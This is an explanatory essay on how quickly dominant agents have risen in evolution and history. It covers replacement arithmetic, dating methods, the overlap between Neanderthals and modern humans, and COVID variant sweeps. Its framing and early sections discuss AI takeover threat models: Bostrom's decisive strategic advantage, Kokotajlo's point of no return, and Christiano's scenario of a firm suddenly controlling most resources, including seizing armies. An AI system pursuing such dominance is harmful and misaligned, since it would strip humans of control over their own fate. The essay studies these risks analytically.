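# How Fast Can a Dominant Agent Emerge? Evidence from Evolution and History

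## What dominance means and how to measure the speed of its rise

An agent is dominant when it holds most of what matters in its surroundings, such as living mass, territory, economic output or armed force, so that the fate of the other agents depends on it. An agent can be a lineage of animals, a species, a people, a state, a small group, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Dominance has shifted many times. Mammals became the largest land animals after the big dinosaurs died out. Humans spread from Africa across the planet and now decide which other large animals survive. The Mongols expanded from the steppe and took much of Asia within a few generations.

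These rises interest biologists and historians in their own right, and they also serve as precedents in the debate over AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich describe the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem". The survival of gorillas now depends on humans, their close relatives, and human survival could come to depend in the same way on more intelligent machines. If that can happen, it matters a good deal whether it would take days, decades or centuries.

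In known cases, dominant agents have taken anywhere from weeks to tens of millions of years to emerge. Part of this range is real, because outbreeding a rival, conquering it and moving into the space it left are different processes. The rest arises because people choose different start and end points and count different things between them.

### Lag, rise time and the point of no return

The lag is the time between an agent's origin, or its decisive innovation, and the start of its rise. The rise time is the time the agent takes to go from 20 to 80 percent of its peak size or share. The political scientist Rein Taagepera defined it this way for the territory of empires, and he applied it to five thousand years of empires in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). Leaving out both ends of the curve avoids having to decide exactly when a slow rise began. Another measure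 is the time until other agents can no longer reverse the shift, which need not coincide with the end of the rise.

In humans, these can be far apart. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* dates the species to about 300,000 years ago and says its population grew from one to eight billion in barely two centuries. The population rose from 20 to 80 percent of today's total (1.6 to 6.4 billion people) in about a hundred years, after a lag some three thousand times as long. Yet much of the harm humans did to other large animals was already irreversible before this growth began. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reports that about half of the land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms disappeared between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that human activity contributed to the loss. Measuring the rise of human dominance from the start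 of the population boom would miss these extinctions, including that of the mammoths.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. He argues that the date of a takeover is the day people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it, which might come years before any visible milestone. Most empires, by contrast, completed their rise but never reached a point where it couldn't be reversed. In Taagepera's data, the median large polity (an independent political unit, from a chiefdom to an empire) stayed above half its peak size for 130 years and then shrank.

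### What to count

Boudry and Friederich describe human dominance by noting that people and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, and that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. Share of mass can mislead on its own. Our World in Data divides the mammal total into 36 percent humans, 59 percent livestock and pets, and 5 percent wild animals. Cattle alone make up 38 percent, so by weight they would be the dominant mammal. Humans are dominant because they decide how many cattle there will be, and share of mass doesn't measure that control.

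The choice of denominator matters as much. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans, who make up a large share of mammal biomass, account for only 0.06 billion of the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in all living things, or about one part in nine thousand. By the same estimates, plants hold roughly 80 percent of the total, and termites hold about as much carbon as humans.

Changing the measure can even reverse the ranking. Wild land animals, including insects, outweigh humans about ten to one. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) multiplied each group's mass by the distance it travels in a year. By that measure, humans exceed wild land mammals, birds and arthropods together about fortyfold. Marine animals still exceed humans, at some 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year compared with 4,000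 billion, though fishing and whaling have cut the marine figure by more than half since 1850.

Humans rank lower still when measured by their place in the food web. Ecologists put plants at level 1, strict plant-eaters at level 2, and predators above them. In *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2013) used what people eat to calculate a human level of 2.21, the same as the anchoveta, a small fish. They also likened humans to pigs and concluded that humans are not apex predators. A species can evidently control a food web without being its top predator.

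For states, Taagepera uses only area and population, because each has a world total that can be divided into shares. Leadership and organisational efficiency have no such total, and the distribution of output becomes speculative for the distant past. Even area and population can rank states differently. Around the year 800, the T'ang empire in China had about 50 million of the world's 220 million people, while the Islamic Caliphate had about 34 million but covered much more land. Area can also exaggerate the dominance of an empire that holds a lot of wasteland. The British empire's record area included Australian desert and Canadian tundra.

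Output and military force are hard to assess separately because those who hold one can sometimes seize the other. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought it likelier that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that such a firm could steal the world's resources unpunished. In response to the common view that a would-be ruler must first control half the world economy, another participant suggested that a small, well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano also described a case in which no share changes until the end. If the importance of different resources changed abruptly, say because AI research capacity suddenly mattered more than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could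 find itself with 90 percent. He judged this not too likely, but anyone who tracked only the old measure would miss it.

### Dominance over whom

A claim of dominance also needs to specify where and over whom. From about 3000 to 600 BC, the world's largest polity was usually Egyptian, but it covered between 0.3 and 1 percent of the planet's dry land outside Antarctica, so its dominance was regional. Dominance over other species is different from dominance within one's own. Humans control the fate of gorillas, but that doesn't determine which humans rule the others.

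No state has come close to holding most of the world. The largest on record, the British empire in 1925, held 35 million square kilometres, about a quarter of the world's land. The closest worldwide precedent is therefore the human species, which has never acted as a single agent. This limits what history can show about a single agent taking control of everything.

In the AI debate, the term for worldwide dominance is "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, adopts his definition. The term refers to a capacity, which an agent may have while owning very little and may decline to use. Whether an agent has it also depends on the opposition.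 The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be harder to achieve than destruction, because the victor has to survive every later attack.

It is uncertain whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. In the reading group, one participant proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. The United States never tried to defeat the Soviet Union, so the question remains open, as it generally does when a capacity is never used.

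### The arithmetic of replacement

Where one population replaces another by growing faster, the rise time follows from a short calculation. Let a newcomer start at size N₀ and grow exponentially at rate n per year, while the incumbent, the agent that is dominant at the outset, starts at M₀ and grows at rate m. After t years their sizes are N₀e^(nt) and M₀e^(mt). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio R between them:

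R(t) = R₀ e^(st), where R₀ = N₀/M₀ and s = n − m.

The growth advantage, s, is the newcomer's growth rate minus the incumbent's. The two rates affect the speed of takeover only through this difference. A newcomer that grows by 3 percent a year against an incumbent's 2 percent takes over as fast as one that shrinks by 1 percent a year while the incumbent shrinks by 2 percent.

The newcomer's share of the total is p = R/(1 + R). While R is tiny, p is almost equal to R and grows exponentially. Once R is large, p creeps towards 100 percent and has little room left to grow. Drawn against time the share makes an S, the logistic curve. The S is awkward to read by eye, but a logarithm straightens it:

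ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln R₀ + st.

The left-hand side is the logit of the share, and its slope is the growth advantage. Epidemiologists judge a new virus variant by plotting the logit of its share over time and measuring the slope, as Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics*. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that a model of the same form fitted a wide variety of cases in which one technology replaced another.

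The rise time now takes one more step. At a share of 20 percent the ratio is 20 to 80, or 1/4. At 80 percent it is 4. The ratio must therefore grow sixteenfold, so e^(sT) = 16, and

T = ln(16)/s ≈ 2.77/s.

This is the time the ratio takes to double four times, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 is 16. With an advantage of 1 percent a year, going from a minor presence to a clear majority takes about 277 years. At 10 percent a year it takes about 28 years, and if the ratio doubles every three days, it takes 12 days.

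New sources of energy have spread through the world market at a middling speed. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, found that a new source such as coal or oil took about 100 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market. The ratio of its share to that of all other sources grew 99-fold in that time, an advantage of about 4.6 percent a year. At that rate, the rise time for a complete replacement is some 60 years.

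All of this measures time from a 20 percent share, so it leaves out the time a newcomer takes to reach that share. That time can again be counted in doublings. Reaching 20 percent takes about 8 doublings from a share of one in a thousand and about 18 from one in a million.

| Growth advantage | From one in a million to 20 percent | From one in a thousand to 20 percent | Rise time (20 to 80 percent) |
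|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 1,243 years | 552 years | 277 years |
| 10 percent a year | 124 years | 55 years | 28 years |
| Ratio doubles every 3 days | 54 days | 24 days | 12 days |

So during a lag, the agent may have no advantage yet, as when a lineage stays small for ages until conditions change. Or it may have had its full advantage from the start but still be too rare for anyone to notice. These two cases are hard to tell apart from the agent's share alone, but we can distinguish them using the logit of the share if someone was counting while the numbers were still small.

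### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation holds only if the growth advantage stays constant and the incumbent neither responds nor catches up. It also covers only gains from growth. A conqueror who captures a capital gains a kingdom all at once, and a catastrophe that removes the incumbent raises the newcomer's share even if the newcomer has no advantage.

The formula fails most plainly when a rival catches up by copying the newcomer's methods, which pushes s towards zero and leaves the ratio where it is. Forethought gives the example of the American and British economies: if one is eight times the size of the other and both grow at the same rate, it will always be eight times as large. An early lead in growth increases the newcomer's share only while the difference in rates lasts. If growth instead accelerates with size, s increases as the leader pulls ahead, and the takeover comes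 sooner than the formula predicts.

Responses by incumbents, or by governments on their behalf, spoiled a well-known forecast. Marchetti and colleagues adopted Fisher and Pry's assumption that a replacement that has reached a few percent will run to completion. They projected future energy use by extending curves that closely fitted more than a century of data. Devezas and colleagues (2008) report that by the end of the twentieth century, natural gas and coal each supplied about 25 percent of the world's energy, whereas the model had projected 52 percent for gas and 10 percent for coal. Marchetti noted that substitution between coal and gas had stopped around 1975, and blamed laws that forbade power plants to burn gas. The curves' good fit to past data did not keep the forecast accurate once the rules changed.

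An advantage can shift with circumstances even without any response. Blanquart and colleagues show that a virus variant which infects the same number of people as its rivals, but sooner, gains ground while the epidemic grows and loses ground while it shrinks, though the variant itself has not changed.

Mammal biomass shows that assuming a constant advantage can give badly wrong results over long periods. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s humans and their domesticated animals weighed about as much as all wild mammals, some 200 million tonnes each. Today humans and their animals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon's team works, puts wild mammals at 60 million. The ratio has grown about eighteenfold in some 170 years, an advantage of 1.7 percent a year, which corresponds to a rise time of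 roughly 160 years. But if we extend that rate back from the 1850s to the year 800 and keep wild mammals at 200 million tonnes, the formula gives only a few tonnes of people and livestock on the entire planet. Taagepera's 220 million people alone would have weighed about 12 million tonnes at today's average weight. For most of the thousand years before 1850, the human advantage over other mammals must have been a small fraction of what it has been since.

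## How scientists and historians date a shift in dominance

The duration of a shift in dominance is the difference between its start and end dates. Both dates have errors, and when the errors are as large as the difference, the dates only set an upper limit on how long the shift took. Historians of empires seldom have this problem, since they can read a state's territory in a given year from a historical atlas. For shifts that predate written records, the dates come from radioactive decay, buried sand, sediment cycles and DNA, and these methods differ greatly in how short an event they can detect.

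### Radiocarbon dating

Living things take up carbon from air or food, including a trace of a radioactive form, carbon-14. The uptake stops at death, and after that half of the remaining carbon-14 decays every 5,730 years. A laboratory measures how much carbon-14 is left in a bone or charcoal sample and calculates when the organism died. The method reaches its limit at about 50,000 years, when about 0.24 percent of the original carbon-14 is left.

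At such ages, even a little younger carbon from the soil causes a large error in the date. If modern carbon makes up 1 percent of a 50,000-year-old sample, the sample contains five times as much carbon-14 as it should and appears to be about 36,000 years old. If the 1 percent is instead carbon so old that it has no carbon-14 left, the sample appears only about 80 years too old. Contaminated bones of this age therefore nearly always look too young. Laboratories now purify samples more thoroughly. Ultrafiltration keeps only the large fragments of collagen, the main protein in bone, and washes out smaller molecules that may carry contamination. Compound-specific dating uses only a single amino acid isolated from the collagen.

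Because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, researchers must calibrate a raw radiocarbon age, converting it into a range of possible calendar dates. They use a curve built from tree rings, cave deposits and other samples whose ages are known independently. The 2020 curve, IntCal20, changed the dating of the last Neanderthals, the close relatives of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, explain that for the period between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, differences between raw ages are almost twice the true differences, probably because the Earth's magnetic field was changing and much more carbon-14 formed in the atmosphere. Two bones whose raw ages differ by 2,000 years may thus be little more than 1,000 years apart.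 Earlier curves did not include this effect and made the period look too long.

Even after calibration, precision varies from bone to bone. Djakovic and colleagues list one French Neanderthal, from La Ferrassie, at 41,696 to 40,827 years ago and another, from Saint-Césaire, at 42,206 to 39,960.

Bayesian phase models combine many dates to estimate when a population arrived or disappeared, since no single bone can date either event. The modeller assumes that all the dates from a layer or toolmaking tradition fall between an unknown start and an unknown end, and adds what the excavation shows about their order, since a lower layer is normally older than the one above it. A computer then tries many combinations of start, end and individual dates, and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements. It produces a range for the start and another for the end, usually at 95.4 percent probability.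 These ranges account for measurement error but not for mistakes in grouping the dates, so the model can return a narrow but wrong range if a bone slipped down from a higher layer or if a different people made the tools than the modeller assumed.

### Dating sand and rock

Luminescence dating measures how long grains of sand have been buried. Natural radiation in the ground pushes electrons into traps in quartz and feldspar crystals. Sunlight empties the traps, so they start to fill when sediment buries the grain. In the laboratory, light or heat releases the electrons and makes the grain glow, and the brightness shows how much radiation the grain has absorbed. Dividing this dose by the dose the site delivers each year gives the number of years since burial.

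Luminescence dating reaches back a few hundred thousand years and needs no bones or charcoal. But the yearly radiation dose depends partly on how wet the sediment was over the whole period, so errors of 5 to 10 percent are normal. *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* gives an age of 43,500 ± 2,900 years for a layer at Aranbaltza in northern Spain. That error is one standard deviation, so the 95 percent range is more than 11,000 years wide. Volcanic ash can be dated much more precisely, by measuring the argon that builds up in its crystals as potassium decays. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) cites an age of 39,280 ± 110 years, obtained this way, for the ash of a great eruption near Naples.

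The best way to date events millions of years old is to measure the decay of uranium to lead in zircon, a mineral that forms in magma. A growing zircon crystal takes in uranium but almost no lead, so nearly all the lead in it comes from decay. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.47 billion years and uranium-235 has one of 704 million years, so geologists can calculate two ages for the same crystal. If the ages disagree, the crystal has probably lost some lead. To date fossils, geologists usually date the layers of ash above and below them, and the fossils' age falls between the two dates.

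Even a dating error below 0.1 percent can amount to tens of thousands of years for events hundreds of millions of years old. Burgess, Bowring and Shen (2014), in *High-precision timeline for Earth's most severe extinction*, found that the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, took 60,000 ± 48,000 years, a range of 12,000 to 108,000 years.

Geologists date the sediment between ash layers by orbital tuning. The Earth's orbit and the tilt and direction of its axis vary in cycles of about 21,000, 41,000, 100,000 and 405,000 years. These cycles alter the climate, which leaves regular bands in sediment. Geologists count the bands and match them to the cycles astronomers calculate. A good match fixes a date to within about 21,000 years, the length of the shortest cycle, but a miscount shifts the dates by a whole cycle. For rocks older than about 50 million years,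 astronomers can rely only on the 405,000-year cycle.

### Dating with DNA

DNA accumulates mutations at a roughly steady rate, which is the basis of the molecular clock. If two lineages now differ at a fraction d of their DNA sites, and each gains μ mutations per site per year, they split about

t = d/(2μ)

years ago. The 2 is there because both lineages have been changing. The rate μ comes from comparing parents with children, from fossils that date a split in the family tree, or from ancient genomes of known age, and any error in it carries over to t. If μ is 20 percent too low, the split appears 25 percent too old.

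A related method dates an ancient individual by counting how many fewer mutations its genome has accumulated than the genomes of living people. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, used it on a Neanderthal from Goyet in Belgium. The ages estimated from different chromosomes averaged 46,000 years, and the middle half ranged from 34,000 to 64,000. Starting assumptions can change the estimated age even more. For a tooth from Couvin, also in Belgium, their molecular model gave an age of more than 100,000 years without radiocarbon dates and about 69,000 with them. Animal bones from the same layer date to between 50,000 and 44,000 years ago.

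Geneticists can date interbreeding more precisely by measuring the lengths of inherited DNA segments. The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits one complete set of Neanderthal chromosomes. In each later generation, recombination swaps pieces between the paired chromosomes, and the Neanderthal segments get shorter. After t generations, their average length is about 100/t centimorgans, or about 1.25 centimorgans after 80 generations. Geneticists use centimorgans to measure how often recombination separates two places on a chromosome.

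*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) applied this to people who lived in central Europe about 45,000 years ago. Their Neanderthal DNA segments showed that the mixing took place 56 to 98 generations before they lived, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. One of these people, from Ranis in Germany, has a radiocarbon date of 46,580 to 43,400 years ago. Adding the interval to that date puts the mixing at 49,000 to 45,000 years ago.

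In *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012) used DNA from present-day Europeans to date the same event to between 86,000 and 37,000 years ago, a range twelve times as wide. They had to count back well over a thousand generations, compared with fewer than a hundred for Sümer and colleagues.

It is much harder to establish how long the mixing between humans and Neanderthals lasted than when it happened. In *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021) found in simulations that the average date can be estimated reliably under many patterns of mixing, but the duration can be recovered only if the mixing is very recent and the exact rate of recombination along the genome is known.

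### Counting dates to estimate population

All these methods date single events. To measure a rise time, researchers also need to know how numbers changed between those events. They often add up the calibrated ranges of all the radiocarbon dates from a region and treat the total as a rough measure of population, on the assumption that more people leave more hearths and bones to date.

Critics point out that the number of dates also depends on where archaeologists have dug and how much old material has survived. The calibration curve adds artificial peaks too. Djakovic and colleagues show that the IntCal20 curve bunches the dates of human remains around 43,000 to 42,000 years ago, which could be mistaken for a population boom. They warn that highs and lows in the number of dates need not reflect real changes. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026)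 gives a similar warning about counts of sites.

Archaeologists can correct for some of this by counting several dates from one occupation as one, allowing for the loss of older material, and checking whether a peak exceeds what chance and the calibration curve would produce. Williams (2012), in *The use of summed radiocarbon probability distributions in archaeology*, recommends at least 500 dates and smoothing over 500 to 800 years, but this smoothing hides any rise that took less time. Smoothing also cannot correct for differences in behavior when one group replaces another. If the newcomers leave more rubbish per person or move camp more often, they will seem to have grown in number even if they haven't.

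### First and last finds

The last known fossil of a species almost always predates its extinction, because the last individual is very unlikely to have been fossilized and found. Signor and Lipps described in 1982 how this can make a sudden extinction look gradual. If ten species die out on the same day, the common ones leave fossils almost up to that day, while the last find of a rare one may be 100,000 years older. Conversely, erosion can make a gradual extinction look sudden, because the last finds of many species cluster just below the missing rock.

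For the same reason, the first known find is later than the true arrival. If researchers measure an overlap from the first find of the newcomer to the last find of the incumbent, their estimate therefore starts too late and ends too early.

The size of the missing part can be estimated. If n finds are scattered evenly over a known range of length R, the true end lies, with 95 percent confidence, no further beyond the last find than

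R × (0.05^(−1/(n−1)) − 1).

With ten finds this is about 40 percent of the range, and with fifty it is about 6 percent. But finds are rarely scattered evenly, since a dwindling population leaves fewer of them. Optimal linear estimation, which Djakovic and colleagues borrowed from palaeontology and conservation science, doesn't assume even scatter. It uses only the last ten or so finds and the gaps between them. Wide gaps near the end suggest that the species survived long after the last find, while if the finds cluster tightly and then stop, the true end was probably close. Neither method can correct errors in the dates themselves.

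### Why older transitions look slower

The measured rate of a change depends on the time between measurements. Suppose a newcomer's share rises from 20 to 80 percent in 100 years and then stays there. Records from the start and end of that century give an average rise of 0.6 percentage points a year. If the second record instead dates from 10,000 years after the first, the average is 0.006 points a year.

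Gingerich (1983), in *Rates of Evolution*, showed how strongly measured rates depend on the interval. He compared changes in the size and shape of animals in darwins (one darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.7, per million years). Laboratory selection experiments lasting a few years averaged 58,700 darwins, while fossil lineages, measured over 3.8 million years on average, changed at 0.08 darwins. The rates differ some 700,000-fold, but the intervals differ about a millionfold, so the difference in interval accounts for most of the contrast. Rates measured over long intervals average out fast bursts, pauses and reversals. There is also a selection effect. Researchers compare animals that are different enough to measure but similar enough to compare, so the amount of change varies far less than the time it took.

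In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) found the same pattern in human technologies. Culture appears to speed up towards the present partly because archaeologists can date recent objects more precisely. After he corrected for the length of time over which change was measured, culture still changed faster than animal bodies did. Part of the difference is therefore real, but directly comparing a rise in the fossil record with one in written history exaggerates it.

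### How long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped

The replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans in Europe shows how much these problems can matter. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004), whose title later DNA evidence contradicts, dated the arrival of modern humans to about 45,000 years ago and the disappearance of Neanderthals to within 15,000 years after that. Southern Spain and Portugal seemed to have been the Neanderthals' last refuge, and *A context for the last Neandertals of interior Iberia* recounts proposals that they survived in the far south until 32,000 to 28,000 years ago. Bones from Spy cave in Belgium gave dates of about 37,000 years.

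Better purification ruled out most of these late survivors. *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology* (2013) notes that two-thirds of the dates from southern Iberia were radiocarbon dates, which are especially vulnerable to contamination by young carbon. An Oxford team redated the Spy bones and found that most were much older than previously thought, according to the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals disappeared from North West Europe earlier than thought* (2021). Just half a percent of modern carbon is enough to make a 42,000-year-old bone look 37,000 years old.

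Higham, Douka and colleagues (2014), in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*, obtained 196 radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Russia and Spain. They estimated that the Mousterian, the toolmaking tradition of European Neanderthals, ended 41,030 to 39,260 years ago. To date the start of the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans, they used the Uluzzian, a tradition found in Italy and Greece that they attributed to modern humans because of teeth from Cavallo Cave in Italy. They estimated that the overlap lasted 2,600 to 5,400 years, at 95.4 percent probability.

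That figure depends on who made the Uluzzian tools. *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* (2015) disputes that the teeth belong with the tools and puts the first secure evidence of modern humans in Europe at no earlier than 41,400 years ago. Counting from then to Higham's range for the last Neanderthals would cut the overlap to between about 500 and 2,200 years, with no change to the radiocarbon measurements.

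The date when Neanderthals disappeared from southern Iberia is also disputed. In *Precise dating of the Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition in Murcia (Spain)*, Zilhão, Anesin and colleagues (2017) used both radiocarbon and luminescence dating and concluded that Neanderthals lasted there until about 37,000 years ago, at least 3,000 years longer than elsewhere. Young carbon doesn't affect luminescence dates, so contamination can't easily account for all of the evidence. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) still treats the date of their extinction in Iberia as uncertain.

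Djakovic and colleagues studied a smaller area, applying optimal linear estimation and the new calibration curve to 66 dates from 18 sites in France, northern Spain and Belgium. Modern humans, represented by their Protoaurignacian tools, appeared in France and northern Spain about 42,650 to 42,270 years ago. Based on their bones, Neanderthals disappeared from the region about 40,870 to 40,460 years ago. Based on the Châtelperronian tools usually attributed to them, they disappeared about 39,800 years ago. The overlap is therefore 1,400 to 2,900 years. An earlier Bayesian estimate of up to 1,600 years falls in the same range.

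The range of 1,400 to 2,900 years understates the uncertainty. It comes from using two markers for the Neanderthals' end and two ways of handling the errors, and isn't a confidence interval. At their 5 percent limits, the same models date modern humans' arrival to as early as about 44,000 years ago and the last Neanderthals to as late as about 39,000, so an overlap of about 5,000 years remains possible even in this one region.

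### What the new sites and genomes changed

New finds then pushed back the date of modern humans' arrival in Europe. *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle* explains that, until recently, the earliest known there were the makers of Aurignacian and Protoaurignacian tools, from about 43,000 years ago. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* (2021) reports three individuals from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria, dated to between 45,930 and 42,580 years ago. All three had Neanderthal ancestors only a few generations back, so the two groups met. Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024) added evidence from Ranis in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*. With these sites, the two groups overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years, even without counting the Uluzzian.

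Yet these early groups did not take over. Sümer and colleagues studied genomes from six people at Ranis and one at Zlatý kůň in Czechia. All seven belonged to one population of a few hundred people, which left no detectable descendants. Counting from the first arrival therefore includes several thousand years before lasting settlement began, around 42,000 years ago.

The other large genome study of 2024, *Neanderthal ancestry through time* by Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, tried to measure how long the mixing lasted. It used 59 ancient and 275 present-day genomes, according to Discover Magazine's *DNA Analysis Reveals 7,000 Years of Human-Neanderthal Relations*, and found that most of the mixing happened in a single period. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024) dates this period to about 47,000 years ago and puts its length at about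 7,000 years. The date is much more certain than the length, because segment lengths are a poor guide to duration. The mixing also probably took place largely outside Europe, before the ancestors of today's non-Africans had spread out, so neither figure measures the overlap in Europe.

In 2026, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues recovered DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. They found no recent modern human ancestry, although modern humans had been in northwestern Europe since about 47,000 years ago. The Neanderthals also showed no buildup of harmful mutations over time, which counts against a slow genetic decline before modern humans arrived.

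Laboratory methods that produce cleaner samples have shortened the estimated overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans. They moved the dates of the last Neanderthals at most sites back to about 40,000 years ago, in some cases by 5,000 years or more. Finds at Bacho Kiro and Ranis lengthened the overlap by moving the dates of the first modern humans back by 2,000 years or more. The Ranis evidence was only partly new, since some of the bones came from excavations in the 1930s, and it took DNA analysis to show that modern humans had made the tools there.

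### Local and continental replacement

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped for so long in Europe partly because replacement happened at different times in different places. At Fumane in Italy, Higham and colleagues found that the Uluzzian tool industry replaced the Mousterian between 44,800 and 43,950 years ago. On the border of Italy and France, the Mousterian lasted until between 41,460 and 40,500 years ago. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) estimates an overlap of at least 3,300 years on the upper Danube and hardly any in northern Europe.

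In some places the newcomers may have displaced nobody. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* (2018) finds a gap of 2,700 to 5,800 years between the last Mousterian toolmakers and the next ones in Cantabria, on Spain's north coast. If the gap is real, the region was empty when the newcomers arrived.

At a single cave, the change could be very quick and still not last. *The three waves* (2023) attributes a layer at Grotte Mandrin in southern France, dated to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago, to modern humans, who arrived at most a year after the last Neanderthal occupation. Neanderthals later came back, since five later layers contain their teeth or tools. Djakovic and colleagues note that France has no evidence of modern humans for at least 12,000 years afterwards. Counting from Mandrin would extend the overlap between the two groups across Europe to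 14,000 years, nearly all of it before modern humans took over for good.

The regional figure is the most useful for estimating a rise time, but it is an upper limit because the time from the newcomers' first arrival to the last Neanderthal includes the periods at either end when one group was rare. If the newcomers in France and northern Spain replaced Neanderthals within 2,900 years because their population grew faster, their growth advantage averaged at least 0.1 percent a year. It may have been many times larger, since the dates cannot show whether the changeover took a century or a thousand years.

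### The shortest transition each method can resolve

Two dates show that time passed between events only if they differ by more than their combined error. If each has an independent error of ±e, the difference has an error of about ±1.4e. The table applies this rule to the examples above, or gives the method's limit where there is one. Dates from layers in a single cave can sometimes resolve shorter gaps, as at Mandrin, because the order of the layers is known and some of the errors cancel out.

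| Method | Shortest transition it can resolve |
|---|---|
| Radiocarbon, single bones | about 600 to 1,600 years, at 40,000 years ago |
| Radiocarbon with a Bayesian phase model | about 1,300 years, for the end of the Mousterian across Europe |
| Optimal linear estimation from about ten dates | about 2,000 years, at 40,000 years ago |
| Luminescence | about 8,000 years, at 43,500 years ago |
| Argon in volcanic ash | a few centuries, at 39,000 years ago |
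| Uranium–lead | about 50,000 years, at 252 million years ago |
| Orbital tuning | about 20,000 years, where the shortest cycle is visible |
| Molecular clock | tens of thousands of years, at 45,000 years ago |
| Length of inherited DNA segments | about 900 years, if the person lived within 100 generations of the mixing |
| Counts of radiocarbon dates | 500 to 800 years, with at least 500 dates |

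## How fast a faster-growing population replaces its rivals

The simplest way for a newcomer to become dominant is to multiply faster than its rivals until they are a small minority. It doesn't have to defeat them. Variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, are the best-measured example, because laboratories sequenced thousands of samples a week while one variant replaced another. Farmers and introduced animals have taken over in much the same way, but more slowly, since they take longer to breed and have to cross land.

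### Three virus variants in Britain

The coronavirus variants Alpha, Delta and Omicron became dominant in the United Kingdom in turn. Alpha first appeared in Kent in September 2020 and caused almost all of the epidemic wave from December to February. Delta reached England in March 2021. According to *COVID-19 due to the B.1.617.2 (Delta) variant compared to B.1.1.7 (Alpha) variant*, its share of UK infections rose from 0.09 percent at the beginning of April to more than 98 percent at the end of June, in about 13 weeks. Omicron was faster, going from rare to dominant in about five weeks. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* dates the first confirmed English sample to 16 November 2021. Omicron made up half of infections by 14 December and 90 percent by 23 December.

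Two papers estimate the growth advantages behind these takeovers. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* (Grabowski, Kochańczyk and Lipniacki, 2022) measures how much the ratio of the new variant's cases to its predecessor's multiplied each week, using the four weeks in which the ratio grew fastest. *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) fits one rate per variant to 281,178 genomes collected from 315 local authorities between September 2020 and June 2021. The table converts both sets of estimates into rise times with the formula T = ln(16)/s.

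| Variant | Weekly growth of the ratio, UK (Grabowski and colleagues) | Rise time | Weekly growth of the ratio, England (Vöhringer and colleagues) | Rise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2.7-fold | 20 days | 1.8-fold | 34 days |
| Delta | 3.2-fold | 17 days | 1.9-fold | 30 days |
| Omicron | 8.1-fold | 9 days | after the study period | – |

The estimates differ partly because Grabowski and colleagues chose the fastest weeks. Delta's actual climb from 0.09 to 98 percent gives a factor of 2.3 a week, which is between the two estimates, and a rise time of 23 days. Delta took more than six weeks just to reach 20 percent.

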